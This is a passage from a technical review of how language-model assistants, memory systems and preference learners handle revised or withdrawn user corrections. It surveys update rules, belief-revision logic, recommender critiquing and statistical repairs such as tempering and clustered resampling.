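On two sets of logic problems, the models were also less accurate when the answer should stay the same than when it should change, at 31% against 81% on one set and 29% against 42% on the other. On short stories that involved tracking a changing situation, they did slightly better when the answer should stay the same, at 64.5% against 56.4%. Models therefore often drop too much after a withdrawal, but not always. The researchers withdrew facts rather than wishes, and wrote those facts to a fixed pattern.

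A learner that estimates preferences would make the same mistake if it counted a withdrawal as evidence for the opposite wish.

### Can better prompts or editing help?

Park and colleagues told five models to think again, using several different instructions. The best kind of instruction raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same. Extra training on the candidate task raised it by 44.5 points on that task, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other datasets.

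Stating the current value explicitly works better. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a reminder of the current value just before the question raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5% to 98% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 42% to 65%. They also tried adding an amount β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracting it from those of the old ones, which brought Mistral to 81% and Llama to 89%. This change multiplies the ratio between their attention weights by exp(2β), so in the example with six old values, setting β to 1 would raise the current value's share from 33% to 79%. Both methods relied on a program that had already identified the current value from known sentence patterns, so they help a model use the right value but not find it.

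IntentFlux introduces StateForge, a method in which a language model tracks the conversation, removes outdated requirements and any conclusions that depended on them, and gives the agent a list of what still applies. This raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. Ordinary summaries of the conversation made little difference, perhaps because a summary can preserve both an old requirement and its replacement. With a perfectly correct list, the score was 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single clear request. The agent could see the old conversation throughout, which may have kept interfering.

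Clearing an agent's history does not reliably help it follow revised instructions. On a subset of DynaRev tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.647 when it carried on after each revision and 0.648 when the researchers cleared its history. Rewriting all the instructions as one up-to-date request raised the score to 0.718, as long as the agent kept its history and the open web page. Resetting the browser lowered the score to 0.586, because the agent had to repeat work it had already done.

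*In-Place Feedback* (2025) takes a more selective approach. The user edits the mistake in the model's previous answer instead of sending another message, and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues from the edited answer, which still contains the correct text before the mistake.

To test this at scale, the researchers had GPT-5-mini or a puzzle solver provide the feedback, and GPT-5-mini make the edits. They also tried an intermediate version, which sent the edited answer as a new message and kept the old conversation. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B had solved by its tenth response:

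| Questions | Ordinary messages | Edited answer, old conversation kept | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Hard maths | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |

Most of the gain on the science questions came from finding and fixing the mistake, while all of the gain on the maths questions came from continuing from the edited answer without the old conversation.

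In a further test on logic puzzles, keeping the old conversation made models better at preserving correct answers. It also made two of the three models worse at fixing errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. This may be why clearing everything didn't help on DynaRev, since an agent loses useful information along with the outdated text.

Editing the model's answer is a limited way to withdraw a correction. It leaves the user's earlier messages unchanged, so a requirement the user typed three turns ago stays in the conversation. It also can't undo actions already taken, such as sending an email.

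In a study by the same researchers, 15 people refined summaries of scientific papers they knew well. They rated editing above ordinary messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. Some complained that ordinary messages led the model to undo changes they had already accepted. Participants gave the highest ratings to a version that let them use both methods, and described restructuring a summary with messages before polishing it by hand. Their corrections were real, but the study didn't separate corrections that withdrew an earlier one from those that fixed a mistake.

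## How should stored preferences change when a new correction contradicts them?

An assistant that remembers preferences between conversations must decide what to do with an old entry when the user contradicts it. Models often mishandle revised requests even within a single task, where they can reread everything the user wrote. Months later, an assistant may have only a line such as "prefers short meeting notes", and keeping or deleting that line affects later requests.

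Suppose Priya has asked an assistant ten times over several weeks to shorten its notes of her meetings. Then she types "make it longer". That could mean at least four things:

| What it is | Why she asked | What should happen to the stored preference for short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She was looking at the wrong document | Nothing |
| Exception | Two colleagues missed this meeting | Nothing, though these notes should be long |
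| Refinement | She wants board meetings covered in detail | Keep it, and add that board meetings are different |
| Preference change | Her new job requires detailed records | Stop using it from today, and store the new preference |

A program that records only the direction of each correction can't distinguish these cases, so its designer can choose only how much contradiction it takes to overturn a stored preference.

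### Weighing the old against the new

The simplest rule counts each request for shorter notes as +1 and each request for longer notes as −1, then adds them up with equal weight. After Priya's ten requests for shorter notes, the score is +10. Ten requests for longer notes bring it to zero, and an eleventh makes it negative. This is reasonable if her preference never changes and her corrections are conditionally independent, because their order then contains no information. If her preference does change, the rule adapts more slowly the longer she has used the assistant. After 100 requests for shorter notes, she would need 101 for longer ones to reverse the stored preference.

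The delay is worse when corrections depend on one another. Suppose she made all ten requests in one afternoon, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The ten requests would count as about 1.8 independent corrections, so two independent requests for longer notes should outweigh them.

Exponential forgetting shrinks the old score before adding each new correction:

new score = γ × old score + x

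With a forgetting factor γ of 0.9, the score after ten requests for shorter notes is about 6.5, because earlier requests count for less. Five requests for longer notes then lower it to 4.9, 3.4, 2.0, 0.8 and −0.2, so the fifth reverses the preference. The score always stays between −10 and 10, so even after a thousand requests for shorter notes, seven for longer ones are enough to reverse it.

Choosing γ is difficult, though, because a low value lets a couple of mistaken corrections overturn a settled preference, while a high one brings back the delay. If the program also reduces the weight of entries as they age, it will lose some that nobody has contradicted, such as a nut allergy that a user should only have to mention once.

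The Kalman filter, which Losey and O'Malley used for robot pushes, offers a way to choose the rate of forgetting. It can assume that the true preference drifts a little between corrections, with variance q, and that each correction has noise with variance r. For a single preference, the steps are:

1. Add q to the variance left after the last correction. Call the result V.
2. Compute the gain, K = V / (V + r).
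3. Move the estimate: new estimate = old estimate + K × (x − old estimate).
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − K) × V.

Without drift, the filter becomes a plain average. With drift, its gain settles at a constant K that satisfies q/r = K²/(1 − K), where q is the drift variance and r is the noise variance. If q is about 1.1% of r, K is 0.1. The filter then multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the new correction, which is exponential forgetting with γ = 0.9 on a different scale. Starting from zero, the estimate also takes five requests to reverse.

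The filter's advantage shows when Priya hasn't used the assistant for a long time. If her preference could have drifted as much in that time as it would across 100 corrections, the gain for her next correction is about 0.55, and a single request for longer notes would be enough.

### Looking for a sudden change

Drift suits tastes that shift gradually, but a new job can change what Priya needs overnight. A change-point model allows for a jump. Suppose that one correction in ten is a slip, and that there is a 2% chance before each correction that her preference has flipped. If p is the probability that she now wants long notes, the program updates it in two steps:

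p′ = p × 0.98 + (1 − p) × 0.02

new odds of wanting long notes = p′ / (1 − p′) × 9

The 9 is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, and the program divides by 9 instead of multiplying if she asks for shorter notes. After her ten requests, p is about 0.25%. One request for longer notes raises it to 17% and a second raises it to 67%, so it takes two to change the record. If she goes back to asking for shorter notes after the first, p drops to 2.5%, and the program has treated the request for longer notes as a probable slip.

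The number of contradicting requests needed to change a stored preference depends on the assumed rates. If one correction in five is a slip, it takes three requests. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent of one another. Priya may ask for longer notes and then "a bit longer still" because the same two colleagues are absent. The second request is then little evidence of her lasting preference, and a program that treated it as independent would change the record because of an exception.

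The fastest rules don't weigh anything. Under latest-wins, the new entry overwrites the old one. Under revocation, the program marks the old entry as no longer valid and stops using it, but keeps it in an archive. In their simplest forms, both react to a single contradiction:

| Rule | Requests for longer notes needed after ten for shorter | Stored preference after one slip |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 11 | Short |
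| Forgetting, γ = 0.9 | 5 | Short |
| Kalman filter, gain 0.1 | 5 | Short |
| Change point, 10% slips and 2% changes | 2 | Short |
| Latest-wins | 1 | Long |
| Revocation at the first contradiction | 1 | Short preference revoked |

The faster a rule responds to a new correction, the less it protects against mistaken ones, and immediate revocation is among the rules most exposed to them. Archiving the old entry makes such a mistake easier to repair, because the program can restore the entry along with its history, which an overwrite would have erased.

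Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated user could not test this trade-off, because the reversal of preferences was always real.

### Rules for changing one's mind

Logicians have worked on a close relative of this problem since the 1980s, under the name belief revision. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out its best-known principles, the AGM postulates, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Write K for everything a reasoner believes, including whatever follows from it, and K∗A for its beliefs after learning A. Among other things, the postulates require that

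- K∗A contains A;
- if A doesn't contradict K, then K∗A is K with A added, plus whatever follows;
- K∗A is consistent unless A contradicts itself.

Requiring K∗A to contain A means always accepting the newest information. That suits a reasoner whose new information is always right, but it doesn't allow for mistakes like Priya's slip. An assistant could still use these principles if it first decided whether to believe her message.

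The postulates also permit a reasoner to discard all its old beliefs when A contradicts them, keeping only A and its consequences. So an assistant could respond to "make it longer" by forgetting Priya's nut allergy without violating any of the postulates.

The same work covers contraction, which removes a belief without adding its opposite, as an assistant should do when a user cancels a requirement.

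The postulates mainly govern a single revision, but people make corrections in series. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) showed in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that the postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and proposed four additional ones. The new postulates apply to a ranking of possibilities by plausibility, because a list of current beliefs doesn't determine what the reasoner should believe when a new observation contradicts them.

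Suppose the assistant ranks what Priya might want like this, most plausible first: short with bullet points, short prose, long with bullet points, long prose. She asks for long notes, so the assistant now believes she wants them long with bullet points. Then she asks for short ones again. Under the original postulates, the assistant could have reshuffled the rest of its ranking in the meantime and might now produce short prose, although she never mentioned bullet points. Darwiche and Pearl require the order among the short options to stay the same while the assistant learns "long". One of their postulates amounts to

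(K∗long)∗short = K∗short

where K stands for the whole ranking. If later information contradicts earlier information, the result is the same as if the earlier information had never arrived. That is how a record should treat a slip that the user takes back.

In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) called Darwiche and Pearl's approach the most dominant one, but found no fully satisfactory solution within the AGM tradition. They proved that the approach's postulates conflict with the logician Rohit Parikh's principle that new information should leave unrelated beliefs alone, so a designer can't fully guarantee both.

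### Was the record wrong, or is it out of date?

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Katsuno and Mendelzon draw a distinction that applies directly to preference change. They use "revision" for taking in new information about a world that hasn't changed, and "update" for bringing a record into line with a world that has. Recording an employee's raise in a database is an update, because the old salary was correct until the raise. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe updates.

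Revision and update can lead to different conclusions from the same new information. Suppose an assistant knows that Priya's colleague Tom drinks either tea or coffee at meetings, never both, but doesn't know which. It then learns that Tom drinks tea. If this is an old habit, the assistant should revise its beliefs by ruling out the possibility that he drinks coffee. If Tom has just taken up tea, the assistant should update its beliefs by working out how each earlier possibility would have changed. He may have been a coffee drinker who now drinks both, so the assistant should leave open whether he drinks coffee.

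When a correction contradicts a stored preference, what else the assistant should review depends on whether the preference was always wrong or has since changed. Suppose the assistant has stored that Priya "prefers short notes". If that was a misunderstanding from the start, anything the assistant inferred from it is suspect too, such as a guess that she likes short emails. If she changed her mind in June, the entry was right until then, and the assistant should give it an end date so that it can still explain why the notes from May are brief.

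### Shoppers who reverse themselves

Recommender systems for online shops dealt with contradictory corrections long before chatbots did. In a method called critiquing, the system shows a product and the shopper asks for a change, such as "like this but cheaper". Contreras and Salamó's *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders* represents a critique as a feature, a direction and a value, so asking for something cheaper than a $300 camera becomes (price, <, $300).

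The earliest systems used only the current critique. Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) introduced incremental critiquing, which also uses the shopper's earlier critiques from the session. The system keeps a list of critiques and drops earlier ones that a new one contradicts. It then scores every product by its compatibility with the list. The researchers reported that this could make recommendation significantly more efficient.

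When someone withdraws a refinement, the earlier correction should apply again, so the system needs to have kept it. Suppose a shopper asks for a laptop under $900, then one under $700, and then one over $750. No laptop can satisfy the last two requests, so the system drops "under $700". She probably still has $900 in mind, but if the system had already discarded "under $900" as redundant, it would now have no upper limit on price.

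People can reverse an earlier correction without having made a mistake or changed their tastes. *Evaluating Compound Critiquing Recommenders* (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) describes a camera buyer who keeps asking for something cheaper until the price is right, then finds that cameras at that price don't have the resolution he needs. He has to undo some of his critiques. He wanted a cheap camera with high resolution all along, and he learned from his earlier critiques that he couldn't have both.

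The same problem affects products the shopper has already turned down. McSherry and Aha point out in *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* that if a system removes these products, it may remove the only one she would accept after ruling out the cheaper alternatives. But if it never removes any, there may be no series of critiques that leads her to a suitable product.

### When old entries do more harm than good

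Assistants built on language models usually store preferences as text and search that text when a request comes in. An outdated entry can match the request as well as a current one. According to *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), if an assistant retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, keeping that entry adds at least ξ × η to the error rate. If ξ is 0.8 and η is 0.5, that is at least 40 percentage points, and the assistant would make fewer errors with no memory at all unless the other entries reduce the error rate by more than that.

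Their system, TEPA, files each entry under a key, such as "length of meeting notes", and revokes an entry when newer evidence under the same key contradicts it often enough. It uses two tests. One estimates how reliable the entry is from s supporting and f contradicting observations:

reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes the entry if this value falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes the entry if there are at least three recent observations and fewer than 34% of them support it.

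Priya's example shows why TEPA needs the second test. With ten supporting observations, reliability would fall below 0.3 only after 25 contradictions, which is slower than equal weighting. If the recent window covers three observations, two contradictions are enough, because a support rate of one in three is just under the 34% threshold. A window of five requires four contradictions. The researchers found that a longer window slowed adaptation, while small changes to the other thresholds made little difference.

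TEPA is more cautious than a method that revokes a stored preference at the first contradiction. It also waits for three supporting observations before it proposes a new entry. A fuller version, TEPA-Full, tests each proposed entry on a few tasks before using it.

The researchers ran simulated users through 160 tasks each, including a phase in which their preferences reversed. The scores are shares of tasks completed correctly, and "about" marks those worked out from published differences:

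| Method | Reversal phase | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry in use (append-only) | 0.138 | about 0.676 |
| Latest-wins | not given | 0.686 |
| Latest-wins, with trials of new entries | about 0.632 | 0.863 |
| No memory | 0.837 | about 0.908 |
| TEPA-Full | 0.872 | 0.910 |

Append-only memory did far worse than no memory after the reversal. The paper understates the gap between latest-wins memory and no memory, because it compares the latest-wins score for the whole run (0.686) with the no-memory score for the reversal phase alone (0.837). Over the whole run, no memory scored about 0.908.

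In the table, TEPA-Full was no better overall than the program without memory, with a difference of 0.002 that could easily be chance. It gained 0.035 in the reversal phase, so it must have lost a little elsewhere. The program without memory probably did so well because fresh feedback from the current session determined the right answer. The test shows that TEPA-Full avoids most of the damage from outdated preferences, but it doesn't show that remembering preferences helped.

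In another test, which tool worked for a task changed without warning. After the change, append-only and latest-wins memory both scored 0.210, compared with 0.309 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA. Latest-wins failed because it stored only successes. The feedback showed that the old tool no longer worked but not which one to use instead, so there was no new entry to overwrite the old one. In a separate benchmark that provided each new fact explicitly, latest-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890.

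The choice of update rule may depend on how people phrase their corrections. When a user says "Make the notes longer," the program can overwrite the stored preference with the new one. "Not like that" doesn't say what to store instead, so the program needs some way to stop using an entry before it has a better one.

The preference and tool tests used fixed rules to decide outcomes and involved no people or language models. The programs also received correct keys. When the researchers gave TEPA a wrong key 20% of the time in the tool test, its score after the change fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Revocation also doesn't help much with long records. On the benchmark's longest version, TEPA scored 0, while append-only memory scored 0.350.

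### Old and new entries side by side

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested language models with existing memory systems. In one of their five tasks, a simulated user updates, reverses or replaces a preference during a long conversation and later makes a request that depends on it. The table shows how often the answer followed the outdated preference:

| What the model could draw on | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
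|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.2% | 16.3% |
| NaiveRAG, a plain search of past text | 59.3% | 22.0% |
| Mem0 | 59.1% | 41.4% |
| A-Mem | 64.9% | 23.8% |
| LightMem | 69.9% | 48.6% |
| MemGPT | 53.7% | 22.9% |
| MemoryBank | 50.6% | 22.6% |
| SuperMemory | 53.1% | 25.1% |

With DeepSeek, the stronger model, all seven memory systems led to outdated answers more often than rereading the conversation did, and four did so with Qwen. A memory system can't pass on everything, and what it leaves out may include evidence that a preference has changed.

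Xiang and colleagues also checked which stored entries Qwen received. LightMem supplied only the old preference in about 71% of cases. A-Mem supplied both the old and new preferences in almost 99% of cases, but Qwen answered only 24% of those correctly. With Mem0, Qwen answered correctly 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% of the time when it received both.

That gap supports removing old entries from use instead of leaving the model to choose between old and new ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the cases where Mem0 supplied only the new entry may have been easier. Nearly half the answers in those cases were still wrong.

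When the researchers asked DeepSeek "Are you sure?" after it answered, its accuracy on this task fell in all the settings they tried.

### Is it a contradiction at all?

All the rules that replace entries depend on recognising when two entries conflict. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error. A system may miss a conflict and keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has said he now hates it, or it may find a false conflict and reject "Dan likes burgers" because it already has an entry about pizza. One of the paper's test users wears a fedora to look classic, a beanie in the cold and a bucket hat on sunny weekends. She then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a system that had replaced each hat entry with the next would suggest only one.

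Conditions are also easy to lose. In another test, a character draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and a system that shortens this to "draws elaborate maps" will get later questions wrong. Similarly, an assistant that shortens "wants long notes for board meetings" to "wants long notes" turns Priya's refinement into a preference change.

One remedy is to store where each preference applies. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does this for an assistant that sells cinema tickets. Each stored preference has a description, a strength and the booking stages it affects. The strength is "hard" for things the user must have and "soft" for things they would like, and unclear cases count as soft. The assistant stores only preferences that the user expresses, not plain choices such as clicking on a cinema. If a new preference overlaps or conflicts with a stored one,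 the assistant updates the stored entry.

In a study with 33 people, final bookings made with the full system left fewer hard preferences unmet than those made with an ordinary assistant, although people were not significantly faster or more successful overall. The system also sorted and filtered the options on screen, so the study doesn't show how much the memory contributed. Letting the latest correction override earlier preferences is still a sensible choice here, because a booking is short and users can see straight away if the list of films no longer matches what they want.

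Even if an assistant stores where a preference applies, it must still decide how much the preference should matter there. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a model only accurate, relevant memories, and its accuracy across three benchmarks still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. In one of their examples, the assistant remembers that the user is a cardiologist. That is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a guideline, but not to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's results favour another. If the user objects to such a recommendation, the assistant should keep the entry unchanged but use it differently.

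## When is it good enough to treat corrections separately, and what are the cheap repairs?

Treating corrections separately is good enough when they don't depend on one another. It can also be good enough when a program only has to pick the best option and doesn't need an accurate estimate of its confidence. Otherwise, simple repairs can make a learner less overconfident, but few of them stop it from learning the wrong thing.

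### The case for the simple assumption

Suppose someone lowers the mug that a robot is carrying and later slows the arm down. If each push affects only its own feature, the reward for both is r₁(a) + r₂(b), where a and b are the two pushes. The normaliser for the pair then splits into two:

sum over a and b of exp(r₁(a) + r₂(b)) = [sum over a of exp(r₁(a))] × [sum over b of exp(r₂(b))]

When the sum splits by push, a learner that scores whole plans and one that scores each push separately get exactly the same likelihood. The sum doesn't split in the two-arm task, because whether the second push squeezes the bag or restores it depends on the first.

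People also don't need to compensate for earlier corrections when they can fix everything in one step, because no side effects are left to repair. People who correct a system without seeing each other's corrections can't compensate for them either, and they don't all share the same circumstances, such as sitting in a low chair. But they may want different things, so a single θ describes them only roughly.

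Spam filters have long used the same shortcut. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probabilities of the words in an email as if each appeared independently. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) notes that such classifiers do well in many domains that appear to contain significant dependencies. One explanation is that the right category only needs to get the highest estimated probability. *Naive Bayes Classification for Subset Selection* (2017) cites conditions under which it does, even though the estimates themselves are wrong. But in an example from the 2013 paper, one redundant feature makes the classifier get one of eight possible cases wrong, however many training examples it sees.

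For a robot choosing which side of the table to use, odds of 243 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 may do no harm, because both favor the same side. But the error matters if the robot stops asking questions once it is 99% sure.

A sequence model requires its own assumptions, such as how far ahead people plan and how much they dislike pushing. In the invented grocery example, a wrong guess about effort made the sequence learner favour the wrong explanation. Modelling histories also takes a lot of data. With ten kinds of correction, a designer has to estimate 9 probabilities if history doesn't matter, 90 if the last correction matters and 900 if the last two do.

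Speed is another reason to simplify. Losey and colleagues started from a fuller model in which the robot should anticipate the person's future pushes. They simplified it because the robot had to respond within seconds or less, and the solvers they cite could not find an exact solution to even a toy problem within one second.

### Testing whether the links matter

A designer can check whether corrections depend on one another by training two models to predict a person's next correction. Both models receive the system's current behaviour and all the earlier corrections, each paired with the behaviour it addressed. One model gets the pairs in their real order, and the other gets them in random order. The designer then compares the models' predictions for people left out of training.

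If corrections are conditionally independent and the person's preferences stay the same, the order of the corrections shouldn't matter, because their joint likelihood is a product with one factor per correction. If a model trained on histories in their real order predicts better than one trained on shuffled histories, either the corrections are linked or the person's preferences changed. Keeping the current behaviour in place while shuffling avoids the ambiguity in Wang and Fitzgerald's control. Training a separate model on shuffled histories also matters, because a model trained only on real histories might do badly on shuffled ones just because they look unfamiliar.

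This test can't detect the low chair. If the woman's hand drags the arm down by the same amount each time, her pushes look alike in any order.

Checking calibration can reveal that kind of error. The designer groups test cases by how many corrections the learner has received, then compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. The table shows what to expect in the bell-curve model of the low chair, if a single push points the right way 75% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.5:

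| Corrections received | How often the learner is right | Average confidence, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 93% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 83% | 99.6% |

A widening gap like this suggests shared errors. If the learner is right less often as corrections accumulate, it is probably inferring the opposite of what some of them meant. Checking this requires knowing the right answers, as when researchers have assigned the goals.

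Randomly assigning single turns to the training and test sets can hide these problems, because the learner may train on the turn just before the one it has to predict. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, measured the effect on models that predict the type of the next turn in a dialogue, such as a question or a confirmation. They controlled whether the training data included the previous turn's example with its label.

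Including it helped a simple word-based classifier when the next turn repeated the previous type, and hurt it when the type changed. In recordings of meetings, the log score rose by 0.221 on repeats and fell by 0.072 on changes. Repeats made up 23.2% of the turns, so the effects almost cancel:

0.232 × 0.221 − 0.768 × 0.072 ≈ −0.004

A full split by turn, which leaks more of each conversation, lowered the overall score on two of the three dialogue collections and raised it on the third. A designer comparing a split by turn with a split by conversation should therefore examine users who repeat their last complaint separately from those who move on to a different one.

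A gap between the two splits means the learner is using neighbouring turns. Without a gap, the turns may still depend on one another, because some learners don't use neighbouring turns. Amini and colleagues found no detectable effect of the previous turn on a fine-tuned language model. Of the 78 dialogue studies they reviewed, 4 reported splitting by window of turns and 22 did not clearly state how they split the data.

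### Giving the evidence less weight

The simplest repair for false confidence is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

P(θ | corrections) ∝ P(corrections | θ)^α × P(θ)

When the power α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when α is 0, the learner ignores the corrections. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, give a formula for α. To model rainfall at many sites, where the full likelihood was intractable, they multiplied the likelihoods of pairs of sites. With 20 sites there are 190 pairs, and each site appears in 19 of them. In a simulation with 20 sites, the posterior peaked in about the right place but was much too narrow.

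For a single weight, their power is

α = H / J

H is the average curvature of the simplified log-likelihood at its peak, which determines how narrow the posterior is. J is the variance of that log-likelihood's slope across batches of data, which reflects how much the peak actually moves. If the simplified likelihood is right, H and J are equal and α is 1. For five pushes with a correlation of 0.5, J is three times H, so α is 1/3, which matches the divisor of 3 for correlated evidence. With several weights, a single power can be right only on average, so Cooley and colleagues also propose an adjustment that rescales different directions by different amounts.

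To estimate J, a designer needs several independent sessions. The designer also has to adjust the power to the number of corrections. In the low-chair example, a power of 1/3 gives the right confidence after five pushes. The same power leaves the learner underconfident after one push (60% confident but right 75% of the time) and overconfident after a hundred (99% confident but right 83% of the time).

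In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) choose the power from the data using Safe Bayes, a method that builds on how well a learner predicts each data point from the ones before it. In their example, the model assumed equal noise everywhere, but half the points had no noise. Ordinary Bayesian learning fitted a needlessly complicated curve, while Safe Bayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. They also tried choosing the power by Bayesian methods, but this gave the evidence far too much weight.

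The data points in that example were independent, so it doesn't show that Safe Bayes works for linked corrections. Within one session, Safe Bayes could easily miss the problem, because all five pushes from the low chair share the same error and the first four therefore predict the fifth very well. A designer would have to score predictions on separate sessions, with the person in a different chair.

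*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* describes another way to choose the power, from Holmes and Walker, which makes the expected information gain equal to what ordinary Bayesian learning would give if the model were correct. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) say that how to choose the power in practice is still an open question. They prove that, under certain conditions, the tempered posterior behaves well in large samples even if the power depends on the data.

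The choice matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are when the corrections come from a single person. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that tempering has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples.

### One conversation, one vote

A cruder repair gives each conversation the same total weight by dividing its log-likelihood by n, the number of corrections in it. OpenAI did something similar when it averaged the loss over all the pairs from one ranking. Dividing by n is tempering with a power of 1/n, which is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated. It is too cautious when someone makes five corrections about five different things, because each gets only a fifth of the weight it would get on its own. Giving each run of linked corrections the weight of one correction would avoid this, if the designer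 can tell where a run begins and ends.

Wang and Fitzgerald use this kind of averaging in their 2026 work on preference pairs when they infer where a person wanted the robot's arm to go. They divide the log-likelihood by the number of pairs, so a correction that yields 30 pairs gets the same total weight as one that yields a single pair.

Some methods have a setting that looks like tempering but serves a different purpose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) learns the weight a user gives each of several rewards from their choices between pairs of outputs. It assumes that the choices are conditionally independent and fits a temperature along with the weights. The temperature describes how noisy each choice is, much like β in the noisily rational model. If a shared error makes a user's choices more consistent, the fitted temperature will tend to fall, making the learner more confident when it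 should be less confident.

### Why tempering cannot turn a conclusion round

Tempering brings the odds closer to even without changing which explanation they favour, as dividing the log-odds by 3 did in the two-arm example. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove a general version for smooth models with a fixed number of weights. In large samples, the tempered posterior has the same centre as the ordinary posterior but is about as wide as if there had been α × n observations instead of n. Their result also covers some kinds of dependent data.

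A strong prior can keep the right explanation ahead for a while. In the two-arm example, each task favours the wrong explanation by about 1.5 to 1 on average. If the robot starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the right explanation, the wrong one overtakes it after about 6 tasks. Tempering with a power of 1/3 delays this to about 18 tasks, but each task still moves the robot towards the wrong explanation on average.

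### Resampling whole conversations

Designers can also keep the estimate and correct only its reported uncertainty. Cluster-robust standard errors do this by adding up the errors within each conversation before squaring them. For five errors of +1, squaring each error and then adding gives 5, while adding first and then squaring gives 25, so the standard error becomes √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Errors with different signs would partly cancel.

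The bootstrap gets a similar result by brute force:

1. Draw conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every correction in the conversations drawn.
3. Fit the learner to this new dataset.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The spread of the fitted weights shows how uncertain they are.

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) used this kind of resampling to study 202 conversations between people and chatbots. He looked for links between measurements of each turn and labels such as whether the chatbot was being manipulative. He found 65 significant links when he treated turns as independent, and 35 of them remained significant when he also resampled whole conversations. Some of the other 30 may be real but too weak for the stricter test to detect. The conversations came from only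 four people, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns.

The simple approach did much better on three public collections of human dialogue, where the stricter test removed none of the significant links in two and 5.3% in the third. In a set of counselling sessions, though, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances typically made the error bars 1.7 times as wide.

Evaluators of language models already use these tools. Miller argued for clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which provides software for such evaluations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), grouping the three answers in each conversation increased most of the standard errors on the main estimates.

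Conversations may not be the right unit to resample either, because one person can have many of them. In the largest group of chats in *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once. If the same person brings the same habits to every chat, a designer should resample people instead.

These methods need many conversations or people, so they don't help a robot with a single user in a single session. Schessl notes that they can also find too many effects when there are few groups or very unequal ones. They can't detect a systematic misreading either. In the two-arm task, every resampled dataset would contain the same misread pushes, so the error bars would be narrow but around the wrong estimate. Long conversations also still influence the estimate more than short ones unless the designer reweights them.

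### Using the end result or the whole history

A learner can avoid misreading intermediate steps by ignoring them. In the example of the article that went from 600 words to 150 and then to 300, the learner would compare only the first and last drafts and conclude that 300 words are better than 600. If the user's target is 400 words, that conclusion is correct, whereas learning from the first correction that 150 words are better than 600 would be a mistake.

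Treating corrections separately works if the person can get close to what they want, as when they had only one simulated robot to correct. It fails if they can't, as with the two arms, or if they give up and accept a poor draft.

The opposite approach is to condition on the full history, which is easy for a language model. This is the only one of these repairs that can represent refinement and retraction directly, but the model still has to learn from examples how later messages change earlier ones. Conditioning on the history informs how the learner interprets the latest message, but to revise what it inferred from earlier messages, it has to score the whole series again after each correction.

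### Data that depend on the learner

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) deals with a different kind of dependence. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it for programs that copy an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. A program trained only on the expert's driving will eventually make a mistake and end up somewhere the expert never went. It has no examples for that situation, so one mistake leads to others.

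If the program errs in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, it can make up to T²ε extra mistakes over T steps. With T at 100 and ε at 1%, that bound is 100, so it could be wrong at every step. DAgger collects examples from the places where the program actually goes:

1. Train the program on the expert's behaviour.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each one.
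4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

With enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε. ε is the error in the situations that the program itself reaches, and u is an upper limit on how much one mistake can add to that cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1 and T and ε are the same as before, this part of the bound is 1 instead of 100.

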